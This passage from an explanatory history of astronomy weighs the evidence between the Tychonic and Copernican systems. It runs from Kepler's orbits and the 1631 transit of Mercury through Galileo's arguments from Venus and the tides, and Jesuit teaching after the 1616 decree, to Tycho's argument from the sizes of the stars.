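| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.881 | 1.524 | 3.54 | 3.54 |

The Earth's row is correct by definition, because its year and its distance from the Sun are the units, so the test is whether the other planets fit the law in those units. If the law is calibrated using only Venus's period and distance, it puts a planet with a period of 365 days at 1.00 AU from the Sun, where the Copernican system places the Earth.

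In Tycho's system, the year and the distance of 1 AU belong to the Sun's orbit around the Earth, so nothing explains why they fit the harmonic law for planets orbiting the Sun. They don't fit a similar rule for bodies orbiting the Earth. The Moon takes 27.3 days to orbit at a distance of 60 Earth radii, so by the harmonic law a body with a period of a year should be about 340 Earth radii away. The solar parallax that Tycho accepted puts the Sun at about 1,150 Earth radii. Tycho's system could avoid the difficulty only if the Sun's motion had a different cause or followed a different rule, as Kepler argued.

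### Where the physics failed

*Kepler's Differential Equations* (2011) credits Kepler as the first to attribute the planets' orbits to a force from the Sun. He wrongly thought that a planet would stop unless something kept pushing it, so he proposed that the Sun pushed the planets sideways around their orbits. In Newton's later dynamics, a planet needs no such push, and the Sun's force pulls it inward.

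Kepler had to assume a great deal to explain the harmonic law. According to Tufts University's *Kepler's Planetary System and the Rudolphine Tables* (2014), he made a planet's period proportional to the length of its path and to its density, and inversely proportional to the strength of the Sun's push. He thought the push weakened in proportion to distance. Since the path lengthens in proportion to distance, the period should vary as the planet's density times the square of its distance. But the observed period varies as the 3/2 power of distance, so he had to assume that a planet's density is inversely proportional to the square root of its distance from the Sun. Saturn would then be about a third as dense as the Earth. Kepler had no independent measurement of any planet's density, so he could not check this.

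Kepler's better orbits could not decide the question either, because they fitted Tycho's system equally well, as he knew. In his textbook, the *Epitome Astronomiae Copernicanae* (*Epitome of Copernican Astronomy*, 1618 to 1621), he gave 18 reasons for rejecting Tycho's system. According to Tufts University, none of them is decisive.

The comparison of causes was still a good reason to prefer a moving Earth, because it did not depend on every detail of the magnetic theory. But Kepler had assumed that the Sun was the source of the motion and then designed a force to produce the orbits he had found, so a sceptic could accept the orbits without accepting the force.

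### The Rudolphine Tables and the transit of Mercury

In 1627 Kepler published the *Rudolphine Tables* for calculating the positions of the Sun, Moon and planets. Their errors for the planets were ten to a hundred times smaller than those of earlier tables, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton’s Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica* notes that these errors could still reach a quarter of the Moon's apparent width. The tables for the Moon were less accurate.

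The tables were hard to use. To find a planet's place at a given time, an astronomer had to solve what is now called Kepler's equation:

*M* = *E* − *e* sin *E*

Here *M* is the time since the planet's closest approach to the Sun, expressed as an angle, *e* is the eccentricity, and *E* is the angle that gives the planet's place on the ellipse. No simple formula gives *E* from *M*, so the user had to find it by successive approximation or from Kepler's tables of approximate solutions.

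Kepler died in 1630, before the first spectacular test of his work. He had predicted that Mercury would cross the face of the Sun, an event called a transit, on 7 November 1631. Observatoire de la Côte d'Azur's *P. Gassendi and the Mercury transit of 1631* describes how the French priest and philosopher Pierre Gassendi watched it in Paris. He projected an image of the Sun about 20 centimetres wide onto a screen in a dark room. After two days of rain and cloud, the Sun appeared, and he saw a dark spot so small that he took it for a sunspot until its movement convinced him that it was Mercury. The assistant who was supposed to time the event had left his post by the time Gassendi called to him.

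*Pierre Gassendi and the Transit of Mercury* (Smith 2014) says Kepler's prediction was off by 13 arcminutes in longitude. According to the Observatoire, the transit came nearly five hours earlier than Kepler predicted, which would mean an error of about 30 arcminutes. By either figure, Kepler did much better than his rivals. The tables of the Dutch astronomer Philips Lansberge were off by more than a degree, and those of Longomontanus by more than four degrees.

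Longomontanus had the Sun circling the Earth and Lansberge was a Copernican, but both men's tables failed. The result favoured Kepler's orbits over theirs, but it did not show whether the Earth or the Sun was at rest. According to Smith, most serious astronomers used ellipses from then on, but very few adopted the area law. By 1680 Newton knew of seven ways to calculate planetary orbits with about the same accuracy, and only two of them used the area law.

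### Cassini's test in Bologna

In the 1650s Giovanni Domenico Cassini tested the halved eccentricity without using Mars. He turned the church of San Petronio in Bologna into a solar observatory, where a small hole in the roof, about 27 metres up, cast an image of the Sun on the floor. The Sun's apparent width should vary over the year by about 7 per cent with Tycho's eccentricity, but by less than 4 per cent with Kepler's. The difference is only about an arcminute, but an arcminute of the Sun's width covers some 8 millimetres of the church floor in midsummer and 21 in midwinter.

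Cassini found the smaller variation, so Kepler was right that the speed really changes. The measurement could not decide between the two systems, because it depends only on the distance between the Earth and the Sun, which is the same at every moment in both. Cassini became the leading observational astronomer of the later seventeenth century, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts him as a follower of Tycho.

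## What the phases of Venus refuted and what they left standing (1610 to 1632)

In late 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus goes through phases like the Moon's. The phases he saw are impossible in Ptolemy's arrangement, but Tycho's system predicts them as well as the Copernican one does, so the phases, like better orbits, could not show whether the Earth moves.

### What each arrangement predicts

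Venus reflects sunlight, so only the half that faces the Sun is bright. When Venus is on the far side of the Sun, that half also faces the Earth and the planet looks full. When Venus is between the Earth and the Sun, its dark half faces the Earth.

Ptolemy kept the centre of Venus's epicycle in line with the Sun, and the usual order of the planets put the whole epicycle nearer to the Earth than the Sun. If the epicycle is as large as this allows, its far edge just reaches the Sun, and one of its diameters runs from the Sun straight towards the Earth. The two ends of a diameter are 90 degrees apart as seen from any other point on the circle. The Earth lies beyond the near end, so from Venus the Sun and the Earth are more than 90 degrees apart, and less than half of the disc appears lit. A smaller epicycle makes the lit part thinner.

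When Venus appears farthest from the Sun, about 46 degrees away, the bright part would cover less than a third of the disc's width even with the largest epicycle. Museo Galileo's *Phases of Venus* describes the bright part as a slender sickle at best.

If Venus circles the Sun, it shows every phase. Its orbit has a radius of 0.72 AU, so its distance from the Earth ranges from 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 AU on the near side of the Sun to 1 + 0.72 = 1.72 AU on the far side. A planet's apparent width is inversely proportional to its distance, so Venus looks about six times wider (1.72 ÷ 0.28) as a thin crescent than when it is full. In modern figures, it grows from about 10 arcseconds to about 60. It is half lit when it appears 46 degrees from the Sun.

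The change in Venus's apparent size was not evidence against Ptolemy. His epicycle for Venus had a radius of about 43 parts on a deferent of radius 60, so the planet's distance varied between 17 and 103 parts, also a ratio of about six to one. In his system, however, Venus could never look small and round.

### Galileo's observations

Galileo described the phases of Venus in letters to several people, reprinted in Galilei's *Lettere* (1996). He began watching Venus in the evening sky around the start of October 1610, when it looked round and very small. It grew while staying round, then began to lose its roundness on the side away from the Sun. It kept a half-moon shape for about a month, and by the end of December it was becoming a crescent. On 12 February 1611 he told the Venetian friar Paolo Sarpi that it was now a very thin sickle. He concluded that Venus could not always be below the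 Sun, where it would never look even half full, or always above it, where it would never look like a crescent.

Calling Venus "round" in early October overstated how much of its disc was lit. A calculation assuming circular orbits gives about 80 per cent, but anything clearly over half was enough to refute Ptolemy's arrangement.

Galileo reported the size of Venus less reliably than its shape. On 1 January he wrote that Venus was about five times as wide as when it first appeared in the evening. With circular orbits, its width would only have doubled since early October, and even if he meant the smallest size Venus can have, the increase would be only threefold. He did much better when he compared Venus directly with the Moon. On 30 December he told Christoph Clavius, the senior Jesuit mathematician in Rome, that Venus in the telescope looked half as wide as the Moon does to the naked eye.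 Venus was then about 28 arcseconds wide, which implies a magnification of about 32. That fits the telescope he recommended to Clavius for observing Saturn, which enlarged areas at least a thousand times (about 32 times in width).

He also explained to Sarpi why nobody had seen the phases without a telescope. Venus is too small and far away for the eye to make out its shape. When he looked at a three-day-old Moon through the wrong end of his telescope, the crescent looked like a round, shining point, just as Venus does to the naked eye.

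### The anagram and the question of priority

Galileo first announced the phases of Venus in code. On 11 December 1610 he sent the Tuscan ambassador in Prague a Latin sentence that Rutgers University's *Galileo Galilei's Anagram* translates as "These are at present too young to be read by me", with two letters left over. The anagram let him claim the discovery but keep it secret while he went on observing. In a letter of 9 January 1611, Kepler tried several solutions, including one in which a red spot shows that Jupiter rotates. Jupiter does rotate and have a red spot, but no telescope of the time could have shown the spot. Galileo had already sent the solution on 1 January, which was that "the mother of love" (Venus) imitates the shapes of Cynthia (the Moon).

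The timing has made some historians suspicious. On 5 December Galileo's former pupil Benedetto Castelli had written to him suggesting that the phases of Venus could confirm the Copernican system. Richard Westfall argued in 1985 that this letter gave Galileo the idea. Palmieri, in *Galileo Did Not Steal the Discovery of Venus’ Phases*, replies that Galileo could not have worked out afterwards how unevenly Venus changes shape, staying at half phase for so long.

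Blåsjö (2021) shows that Galileo could have simulated his early data on the phases of Venus. Blåsjö blacked out half of a round white lamp and pointed its white half at a "Sun" 4.34 metres away. He photographed the lamp from points on a circle six metres in radius, centred on the "Sun", which represented the Earth's orbit. The photographs reproduced the long half phase. This defeats Palmieri's argument, but as Blåsjö says, it is not evidence that Galileo invented anything.

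The case against Ptolemy does not depend on the answer, because the Jesuits had seen the same thing. In April 1611 Cardinal Robert Bellarmine asked the mathematicians of the Roman College about Galileo's discoveries. Their reply of 24 April appears in Galilei's *Le opere. Volume XI. Carteggio 1611-1613* (2001), an edition of his correspondence. Unlike Galileo, they saw Saturn as an oval rather than three separate stars, and Clavius doubted that the Moon's surface was really uneven. But they called it "very true" that Venus waxes and wanes like the Moon. They had seen it nearly full in the evening sky, then as a narrowing crescent, and later as a crescent in the morning. Venus reached half phase on 18 December 1610, so if they remembered correctly, they had seen it nearly full well before Galileo explained his discovery to Clavius on 30 December.

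Books date the discovery of Venus's phases to either 1610 or 1613. Galileo observed them in 1610 but did not publish them until his *Letters on Sunspots* in 1613, according to the University of Oxford's *The phases of Venus, 1610-23*. Astronomers could read about them earlier because in 1611 Kepler printed Galileo's letter of 1 January in the preface to his *Dioptrice*, a book on lenses.

### Which systems survived

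The phase and apparent size of Venus depend only on the relative positions of the Sun, Venus and the Earth, and Copernicus and Tycho agreed on those positions. Graney (2017) therefore says in *Strange Tales of Galileo and Proving* that the observations "proved nothing about Earth's motion".

The phases refuted only part of Ptolemy's astronomy. An astronomer could accept them and still keep Ptolemy's circles for Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. Ptolemy's theory did not fix the scale of each planet's circles, so an astronomer could enlarge those of Venus until the centre of its epicycle reached the Sun, which would make Venus circle the Sun. Doing the same for Mercury gives Martianus Capella's old scheme. According to Vanin, the German astronomer Valentin Naboth had printed a diagram of it in a school textbook in 1573. Wittich's diagram of 1578 and the systems of Ursus and Roeslin were also consistent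 with the phases.

Galileo claimed more than this when he told Clavius that the Sun was without any doubt the centre around which all the planets revolve. The phases of Venus are not evidence that Jupiter orbits the Sun. Others accepted his observations without accepting his conclusion. In May 1611 his friend Paolo Gualdo wrote from Padua that he had not found one philosopher or astrologer willing to agree that the Earth moves. He advised Galileo to be content with the fame he had won by observing the Moon and Jupiter's satellites.

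### The argument from the tides

Galileo needed an effect that only a moving Earth could produce. He thought he had found one in the tides, and he devoted the whole fourth day of the four-day conversation in his *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems* (1632) to the argument.

Galileo's argument from the tides adds the Earth's two motions together. The Earth travels around the Sun at 29.8 kilometres a second, and its rotation carries a point on the equator at about 0.5 kilometres a second. The two motions are in the same direction at midnight and in opposite directions at noon, so the point's speed varies between about 30.3 and 29.3 kilometres a second. Galileo thought this daily change made the seas pile up at one end of their basins and then the other, like water in a barge that speeds up and slows down.

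If this explanation of the tides worked, it would refute the Tychonic and semi-Tychonic systems, because it requires the Earth both to rotate daily and to orbit the Sun yearly. It fails because the yearly motion adds almost exactly the same velocity to the land and the water throughout the day. The only large daily change in velocity comes from the rotation, and it would be the same if the Earth rotated in place. Rotation alone gives each point a steady acceleration towards the Earth's axis, which makes the Earth bulge at the equator but does not cause tides.

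Galileo's own reasoning earlier in the *Dialogue* should have made him suspicious of the argument. He describes a cabin below decks where dripping water, fish and butterflies behave the same whether the ship is in harbour or sailing smoothly. People cannot feel a steady motion that everything around them shares, and the Earth's motion around the Sun is very nearly steady over a single day.

Galileo's theory also conflicts with the observed tides. The cause he proposed should produce one high tide a day, at about the same hour, but most coasts have two, and they come about 50 minutes later each day, in step with the Moon. Galileo attributed the second tide to the shape and depth of the sea basins, and he rejected Kepler's suggestion that the Moon attracts the water. Graney also accuses him of leaving out data that did not fit. Einstein later blamed the mistaken theory on Galileo's longing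 for a mechanical proof that the Earth moves.

### The paths of sunspots

The argument from sunspots is better. The Sun and its spots rotate in a little under a month, around an axis tilted about seven degrees from the perpendicular to the ecliptic. Seen from Earth, the paths of the spots therefore change shape over the year. They are straight but slanted in early June and early December, and curve in opposite directions in March and September.

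In the Copernican system, this follows from the Sun's rotation and the Earth's yearly orbit, because an observer on Earth sees the tilted Sun from a different side each season. Galileo argued that if the Earth is at rest, the Sun needs several motions at once, including one that continually changes the direction of its axis.

But the paths of sunspots do not prove that the Earth moves. Changing from Copernicus's system to Tycho's means subtracting the Earth's position from everything. This leaves the direction of the Sun's axis unchanged, so the spots follow the same paths seen from the Earth. The Sun also doesn't need an extra yearly motion to keep its axis pointing the same way. Galileo himself argued in the *Dialogue* that the Earth's axis keeps its direction without one as the Earth orbits the Sun, and the same reasoning applies to a Sun that orbits the Earth.

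Tycho's own version still has a difficulty, because if the Earth does not turn, the Sun's axis must turn with the rest of the sky once a day. This is awkward, but Tycho already had the whole sky turning daily. The difficulty disappears in a semi-Tychonic system, where the Earth rotates daily.

Galileo counted the motion of sunspots among his three best arguments for Copernicus, but in the 1610s he thought their paths across the Sun were always straight. As Blåsjö describes, he changed his mind only after the Jesuit Christoph Scheiner published a detailed study of the paths in 1630, and then claimed to have discovered their curvature independently. Scheiner knew the evidence better than Galileo did, but still believed the Earth was at rest.

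Kepler had been more careful about what a rotating Sun would prove. His 1609 theory required the Sun to rotate, and in a letter of January 1611 he wondered whether Galileo had seen it rotate. He added that such an observation would be good news for his book on Mars but would not yet give Copernicus the victory.

### Why the *Dialogue* never names Tycho's system

The *Dialogue* compares Copernicus's system with Ptolemy's, even though Galileo had known for more than twenty years that Ptolemy's arrangement of Venus was wrong. Galileo often cites Tycho's observations and praises him as an observer, but never mentions Tycho's system.

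One explanation is that Galileo did not think Tycho's system was a finished theory. Vanin finds only two references to it in all of Galileo's works. In a 1619 discourse on comets, published under the name of his pupil Mario Guiducci, Galileo says that Tycho had not completed what he promised. In *Il Saggiatore (The Assayer)* of 1623, he sees no reason to prefer Tycho to Ptolemy and Copernicus, who had both left complete systems. Galileo's contempt seems genuine and was fair to Tycho's own work, but it was a poor excuse after Longomontanus published his tables in 1622.

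Critics suspect that Galileo left Tycho's system out of his Dialogue (1632) to avoid arguing against it. When the choice is only between Ptolemy and Copernicus, every argument against Ptolemy looks like an argument for Copernicus, and the phases of Venus seem to settle the matter. But Tycho's system predicts the same phases, so they can't decide between it and Copernicus's. Catholics also had a strong reason to consider Tycho's system, because in 1616 the Church had forbidden them to defend the Earth's motion as true.

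The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica* offers a different reading, that the whole Fourth Day is directed against Tycho's system without naming it. This fits the book's design well, because Galileo did not need the tides to defeat Ptolemy, yet he had wanted to name the whole book after them until the censors made him change the title. He also proposed looking for a yearly shift in a star's position by watching it against a beam on a distant mountain. Finding such a shift would count against Tycho's system as well as Ptolemy's.

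These explanations are compatible. Galileo could have despised Tycho's system, known that the phases had not refuted it, and believed that the tides did. But if he knew that the phases had not refuted it, he should have told his readers, because anyone who rejected his theory of the tides was left to choose between two systems when there were three.

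## Why Jesuit astronomers taught Tycho's system after 1616

When Galileo published the *Dialogue* in 1632, he left out Tycho's system, although the Jesuits, a Catholic order with hundreds of colleges, were already teaching it. Twenty-five years earlier, Jesuit astronomers still taught Ptolemy's system. Historians disagree about whether the Jesuits adopted Tycho's system because of the evidence or because the Church and their own order had left them no alternative.

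### Clavius and the Roman College

Clavius wrote the order's standard astronomy textbook, which went through many editions from 1570. It taught Ptolemy's system and rejected the Earth's motion as contrary to physics and Scripture. Clavius also disliked Tycho's system, and complained in a 1595 letter to Magini, which Vanin quotes, that it confused the whole subject by putting Mars lower than the Sun. In his last edition, of 1611, he mentioned the new telescopic discoveries and told astronomers to consider how to arrange the heavens to fit them. He died a few months later without proposing an arrangement.

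By 1614, Scheiner, who taught at the Jesuit university of Ingolstadt, and his student Johann Georg Locher favored a system like Tycho's. Locher called for one in his *Mathematical Disquisitions*, where he accepted that Venus circles the Sun. An excerpt from Graney's book *Setting Aside All Authority*, printed in Church Life Journal, covers Locher's six main arguments against Copernicus. Only the first involved Scripture, and Locher admitted that the Copernicans could answer it. He thought they would have more trouble with the other five, which concerned Aristotle's physics of motion and the enormous size and distance of the stars in a Copernican universe.

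Locher published two years before Rome's 1616 decree against Copernicus, so the decree cannot explain his choice. But Scheiner was not free to teach whatever he liked in 1614. The order's 1599 plan of studies, the *Ratio Studiorum*, required philosophy teachers to follow Aristotle in everything important unless he contradicted the faith. Claudio Acquaviva, the head of the order, demanded "solid and uniform" teaching in letters of 1611 and 1613, and Jesuit authors needed approval from the order's censors before printing. In May 1615, ten months before the decree, Piero Dini, a churchman in Rome, wrote to Galileo that many Jesuits secretly agreed with Copernicus but kept silent.

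### What the decree banned

In February 1616 the Roman Inquisition asked its theologians to assess two propositions, that the Sun stands still and that the Earth moves. They answered in less than a week. On 24 February they judged the first "formally heretical" and the second "at least erroneous in faith" (Kelly 2026, *Galileo's Three Repudiations of Copernicanism*). The Inquisition never turned this verdict into a formal condemnation. *The Inquisition's Semicolon* (2014) reports that the Inquisition filed the statement away and that the public learned of it only after Galileo's trial.

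The public decree came on 5 March from a different body, the Congregation of the Index, which censored books. Its full text, in *1616 Decree of the Holy Congregation for the Index against Copernicanism*, calls the Earth's motion false and "altogether contrary to the Holy Scripture", but not heretical. *What does the Decree on Copernicanism Say?* explains that the Congregation could only ban or correct books, not define doctrine. The Congregation suspended two of the Copernican books and banned the rest.

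| Work | Ruling in 1616 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Copernicus, *De Revolutionibus* | Suspended until corrected | Corrections published in 1620 |
| Diego de Zúñiga, a commentary on Job | Suspended until corrected | No corrections published |
| Paolo Antonio Foscarini, a letter reconciling Copernicus with the Bible | Banned outright | Ban kept until the nineteenth century |
| All other books teaching the same | Banned outright | General ban dropped in 1758 |

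Science in Christian Perspective notes that Copernicus's was the only book for which the Congregation ever announced specific corrections. The Vatican Observatory prints all eleven. They are short, and most turn an assertion into a supposition. Copernicus may "assume" that the Earth moves, and the title of one chapter becomes "On the Hypothesis of the Triple Motion of the Earth". Another chapter is changed to say that it makes no difference whether the Earth is at the centre, so long as the calculations agree with what astronomers see. The censors were writing into Copernicus's own text the attitude Osiander had recommended in his unsigned foreword.

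A Catholic astronomer could therefore still calculate with the Copernican system and discuss it as a hypothesis, but he could not defend it as true. In practice he also needed permission to read the book, and Kelly cites a count of 32 requests for licences between 1616 and 1632. Palumbo reports in *…that the Earth moves and the Sun stands still* that the Jesuit theologian Adam Tanner told his readers in 1621 that nobody could safely defend the Earth's motion any longer. Galileo's sentencing in 1633 made even discussing the system as a hypothesis look dangerous, because he had claimed that his *Dialogue* stayed within the rules.

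### The textbooks

Tycho's system suited a Jesuit teacher in this position very well, because it agreed with the telescope and left the Earth at rest.

Giuseppe Biancani, who taught mathematics at Parma, taught Tycho's system in his textbook *Sphaera mundi*, which he had written by about 1615 but published only in 1620. He wrote that Copernicus's opinion was false and should be rejected, even though that opinion had better proofs and arguments, and that this had become much more certain since the Church condemned it. He came about as close as he safely could in print to admitting that he was obeying the Church.

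His pupil Riccioli gave a very different impression in the *Almagestum Novum* of 1651. Graney (2011), in *126 Arguments Concerning the Motion of the Earth*, summarises the arguments Riccioli collected there, 49 for the Earth's motion and 77 against. Only two of the 126 were religious. Riccioli rejected most of the arguments on both sides, including many that would have supported his own position. He relied on the sizes of the stars and the lack of observed effects from the Earth's rotation. He presented a stationary Earth as the least absurd option and did not claim that the theory was complete.

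In the same year the head of the order, Francesco Piccolomini, issued a list of 65 philosophical propositions that Jesuits were not to teach, including the daily motion of the Earth. Discipline can't have been perfect, because Vanin lists Gabriele Beati, who published a textbook in Rome in 1662, as leaning towards a semi-Tychonic system, in which the Earth turns daily. Other Jesuits preferred Riccioli's version or Capella's old scheme. They all rejected a resting Sun but agreed on little else.

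### The calendar in China

The Jesuits also took Tycho's system to China. In June 1629 the court's astronomers predicted a solar eclipse badly, while Xu Guangqi, a high official and Catholic convert, did better with European methods. The emperor put him in charge of reforming the calendar, whose accuracy was a matter of state because issuing it was one of the emperor's duties. Xu brought in Jesuit astronomers, among them Johann Schreck, Giacomo Rho and Johann Adam Schall von Bell, and by 1635 they had produced a large collection of treatises in Chinese. The treatises used Tycho's system for the planets, largely in the form that Longomontanus had given it. The Ming dynasty fell before adopting the new calendar, but the Qing adopted it almost at once and put Schall in charge of the astronomical bureau.

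In 1742 Ignaz Kögler and his Jesuit colleagues in Beijing replaced the circles for the Sun and the Moon with Kepler's ellipses. They kept the Earth at rest, at one focus of the Sun's ellipse. This ellipse has the same size and shape as the Earth's in Kepler's theory, so keeping the Earth at rest did not change the predictions. Around 1760 another Jesuit, Michel Benoist, described the Copernican system to the emperor on a map of the world, but the official calendar remained based on the rules of 1742 until the Qing dynasty fell in 1912.

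The Chinese court had no reason to care about the Book of Joshua or the decree of 1616. It wanted good eclipse predictions, and the Jesuits produced them using Tycho's system, with the Earth at rest. This shows that the system was serviceable for astronomy, but not that the Jesuits would have chosen it freely, since they were under the same rules in Beijing as in Rome.

### Obedience or evidence

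Graney argues that the scientific case against Copernicus was strong and that the Church's advisers knew it. His best example is Francesco Ingoli, a churchman who debated Galileo in Rome and wrote up his side in January 1616, just before the decree. Ingoli gave thirteen mathematical, five physical and four theological arguments. He cited Tycho far more often than Aristotle or Ptolemy, and he invited Galileo to answer only the weightier mathematical and physical points. The historian Maurice Finocchiaro thinks that the Inquisition probably commissioned the essay and that its theologians relied on it. Ingoli was later in charge of correcting Copernicus's book.

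Graney also points to a 1615 letter in which Bellarmine wrote that if someone truly demonstrated the Earth's motion, the Church would have to reinterpret the biblical passages that seemed to deny it. Bellarmine doubted that such a demonstration existed. The French Jesuit Honoré Fabri said much the same in print in 1661. On this view, the Church kept the literal reading of Scripture because the best astronomy of the day did not contradict it.

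Vanin thinks the Jesuits' conversion was forced. He quotes later Jesuit textbooks that praise Copernicus but cite Scripture or the cardinals' decree as the reason for not following him. Claude François Milliet Dechales wrote in 1674 that the Copernican hypothesis would be "absolutely divine" if it were not contrary to Scripture. Even Riccioli called Copernicus a Hercules who had carried what many Atlases before him could not. Vanin agrees with the French astronomer Jean-Baptiste Delambre, who said Riccioli argued like a lawyer who knows his case is lost, and would have been a zealous Copernican without his Jesuit robe.

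The textbooks are good evidence for the 1660s and 1670s. Vanin's evidence for secret Copernicans is weaker, because nearly all of it is hearsay from people outside the order, many of whom wanted it to be true. Descartes inferred from Scheiner's book on sunspots that Scheiner must agree with Copernicus. In 1634 the French scholar Nicolas-Claude Fabri de Peiresc passed on a remark by the Jesuit Athanasius Kircher that Clavius had really sided with Copernicus, which is hard to reconcile with what Clavius published. Clavius's 1595 complaint about Tycho doesn't support Vanin either, because Clavius preferred Ptolemy and made the complaint 21 years before the decree.

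The rules allowed Riccioli to praise heliocentrism as a hypothesis, so his praise doesn't show that he believed it. He also rejected many arguments for his own side, which someone arguing only out of obligation would hardly have done. But he plainly would not have been free to publish if the total had favored heliocentrism, and Graney's count of mostly scientific arguments cannot capture that constraint.

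Both explanations predict the same printed books after 1616, so those books alone can't settle which is right. Better evidence would be what Jesuits wrote when they did not expect a censor to read it, such as private letters and students' lecture notes. Manuscripts from before the censors changed them, together with the censors' reports, would be better still, because they would show which system each author originally favored. Vanin would be right if many authors had to remove support for Copernicus, and Graney would be right if the drafts already argued for Tycho.

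The dates suggest that each explanation fits a different period. Judging by Locher's book, a competent astronomer in 1614 could probably reject Copernicus mainly on the evidence, even with Acquaviva's letters in force. Obedience better explains why the order kept to a stationary Earth for so long afterwards. Bellarmine's rule also required Copernicans to supply a demonstration, while followers of Tycho only had to show that there was still room for doubt. A Jesuit could therefore think that Copernicus was probably right and still feel bound to teach Tycho's system.

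### How the Church withdrew the ban

By the 1740s Roger Boscovich, the leading Jesuit astronomer in Rome and a teacher at the Roman College, no longer seriously argued for Tycho's system. In a 1746 work on comets he wrote that he held the Earth to be at rest out of respect for Scripture and the Inquisition. He then calculated as if it moved, reasoning that the appearances were the same. A year later he suggested that the whole space containing the Sun, the planets and the stars might move so as to keep the Earth still, while everything inside that space obeyed Newton's laws. This full change of coordinates, with the stars included, let him comply with the decree while doing Copernican astronomy.

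In 1757 Pope Benedict XIV ordered the general ban on Copernican books removed. The Jesuit Pietro Lazzari, who advised the Congregation of the Index, had argued that the reasons for the ban no longer applied, since the best astronomers now accepted the Earth's motion and Newton's physics supported it. The new Index of 1758 left out the general ban but still listed the books of Copernicus, Zúñiga, Foscarini, Kepler and Galileo by name. According to Palumbo, many people noticed the ambiguity.

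The ambiguity led to a dispute when Giuseppe Settele, a priest and professor at Rome's university, tried to publish the second volume of his astronomy textbook. Filippo Anfossi, the Dominican who licensed books in the city, cited the decree of 1616 and refused permission because Settele treated the Earth's motion as a fact. The astronomer Juan Casanovas, quoted in the Vatican Observatory's *Giuseppe Settele and the final annulment of the decree of 1616*, says that there would have been no difficulty if Settele had written "supposing" that the Earth moves. Settele refused and appealed to Pope Pius VII.

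Another Dominican, Maurizio Benedetto Olivieri of the Inquisition, took his side. Olivieri argued that the theologians of 1616 had condemned a moving Earth that the physics of their time made absurd, and that modern astronomers had removed the absurdity. His evidence included stellar aberration, experiments with falling bodies, and a parallax that Giuseppe Calandrelli in Rome wrongly claimed to have measured.

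The Inquisition cleared Settele's book on 16 August 1820. *Decree of Approval for the Work "Elements of Astronomy" by Giuseppe Settele* describes the Earth's daily and yearly motions as "the common opinion of the astronomers of our time". That is a lower standard than the demonstration Bellarmine had wanted in 1615. Anfossi kept objecting, and in 1822 the cardinals ruled that Rome's licensers could no longer refuse a book for teaching the Earth's motion. The next edition of the Index, in 1835, dropped all five named books, three years before Bessel published the parallax of a star.

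## The argument from the sizes of the stars (1588 to 1835)

Locher and Riccioli took their main argument against the Earth's yearly motion from Tycho. Any good astronomer of the time could observe that the stars look like small disks and show no annual parallax. If the Earth circles the Sun, these two observations imply that every star is enormous. The reasoning is correct, but the disks are not the real bodies of the stars, and astronomers did not fully explain them until 1835.

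### From apparent size to real size

A star at distance *D* with an apparent width *t* has a real width of *t* × *D*, with the angle in radians. Its annual parallax *p* is the angle that the radius of the Earth's orbit would cover as seen from the star, so the full width of the orbit is 2*p* × *D*. Dividing one width by the other removes the distance:

star's width ÷ width of the Earth's orbit = *t* ÷ 2*p*

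An astronomer who sees no parallax knows only that *p* is below some limit, which puts a lower limit on the star's width. Placing the star farther away makes *p* smaller and the star larger, so it does not help a Copernican.

In a letter to Rothmann, which Blair translates, Tycho considered a third-magnitude star, of middling brightness, with an apparent width of one arcminute. He could have detected a total yearly shift (2*p*) of about the same size but saw none, so if the Earth orbited the Sun, the star had to be at least as wide as the Earth's orbit. By his figures, the orbit was 2,284 Earth radii wide and the star would be about 7,850,000 Earth radii away. Some of the brightest stars looked two or almost three arcminutes wide, which would make them two or three times as wide as the orbit. According to Vanin, Tycho gave the faintest stars a width of 20 arcseconds, which would make them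 a third as wide as the orbit.

The Earth's orbit is about 215 times as wide as the Sun. This ratio follows from the Sun's apparent width of 32 arcminutes, so Tycho could estimate it without knowing the Sun's true distance. Even the faintest visible star would therefore be about 70 times as wide as the Sun.

In Tycho's own system the stars could lie just beyond Saturn. *Of Mites and Men* (Graney 2018) translates a 1606 chapter in which Kepler puts Tycho's stars at a distance of about 14,000 Earth radii. At that distance a third-magnitude star would be about twice as wide as the Earth and less than half as wide as the Sun. The huge star sizes in the Copernican system follow from geometry, but the Copernicans disputed Tycho's judgement that they were absurd.

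### The Copernican replies

Rothmann answered in April 1590 by asking what was absurd about a star as wide as the Earth's orbit. He challenged Tycho to prove that such a star was contrary to nature or to God's will, and added that a greater king deserves a greater palace. Graney reports Riccioli's complaint that the Copernicans could answer the argument only by appealing to God's power. Vanin thinks Rothmann was mostly appealing to common sense, since his point still holds with "nature" in place of "God". Vanin is right about the logic, because no law known in 1590 limited the size of a star.

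Kepler accepted even larger stars than Tycho had described. In the chapter of 1606 he assumed that the sphere of the stars is as many times wider than Saturn's orbit as Saturn's orbit is wider than the Sun. That put the stars about 34 million Earth radii away, with an annual parallax of about 9 arcseconds, which nobody could have detected. At that distance the Earth's orbit would look about 18 arcseconds wide, so a star that looked three arcminutes wide would be 10 times as wide as the Earth's orbit, or about as wide as Saturn's. Kepler gave Sirius an apparent width of four arcminutes, so it had to be larger than the whole planetary system.

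He argued that a stationary Earth had worse consequences. To circle the Earth daily at the distance the ancients gave it, Saturn would have to cover more than two million German miles an hour, but in the Copernican system it covers only 300 German miles an hour. (He used half the circumference by mistake, so the first figure should be doubled.) He also pointed out that the Earth's radius is three million times a man's height, while the sphere of the stars is only about three thousand times as wide as the planetary system. He thought that people who accepted the first proportion should not object to the second.

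Kepler's comparison of speeds is a good argument for the Earth's daily rotation, but it does not support the yearly motion. In a semi-Tychonic system, such as those of Ursus and Longomontanus, the Earth rotates, so the stars do not need enormous speeds, and they can still be small and near. Riccioli objected that whichever body rotates makes one turn a day, so the rates are proportionally the same. He also said that if Copernicans could use divine power to explain huge stars, their opponents could use it to explain huge speeds.

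Philips Lansbergen, whose tables failed the test of 1631, welcomed the giant stars. According to Graney, he wrote in a popular book of 1629 that each star was about as large as the Earth's orbit, and he described the region of the stars as a forecourt to God's palace. Vanin objects to treating this as typical of Copernicans, because Lansbergen was a Calvinist preacher writing for the public.

None of these replies points out a mistake in Tycho's geometry. They show that a Copernican could consistently believe in giant stars if he accepted that the Sun was far smaller than any of them. Kepler gave a better answer in his *Epitome*, where he denied that the apparent widths were real and treated the stars as points of light.

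### What the telescope changed

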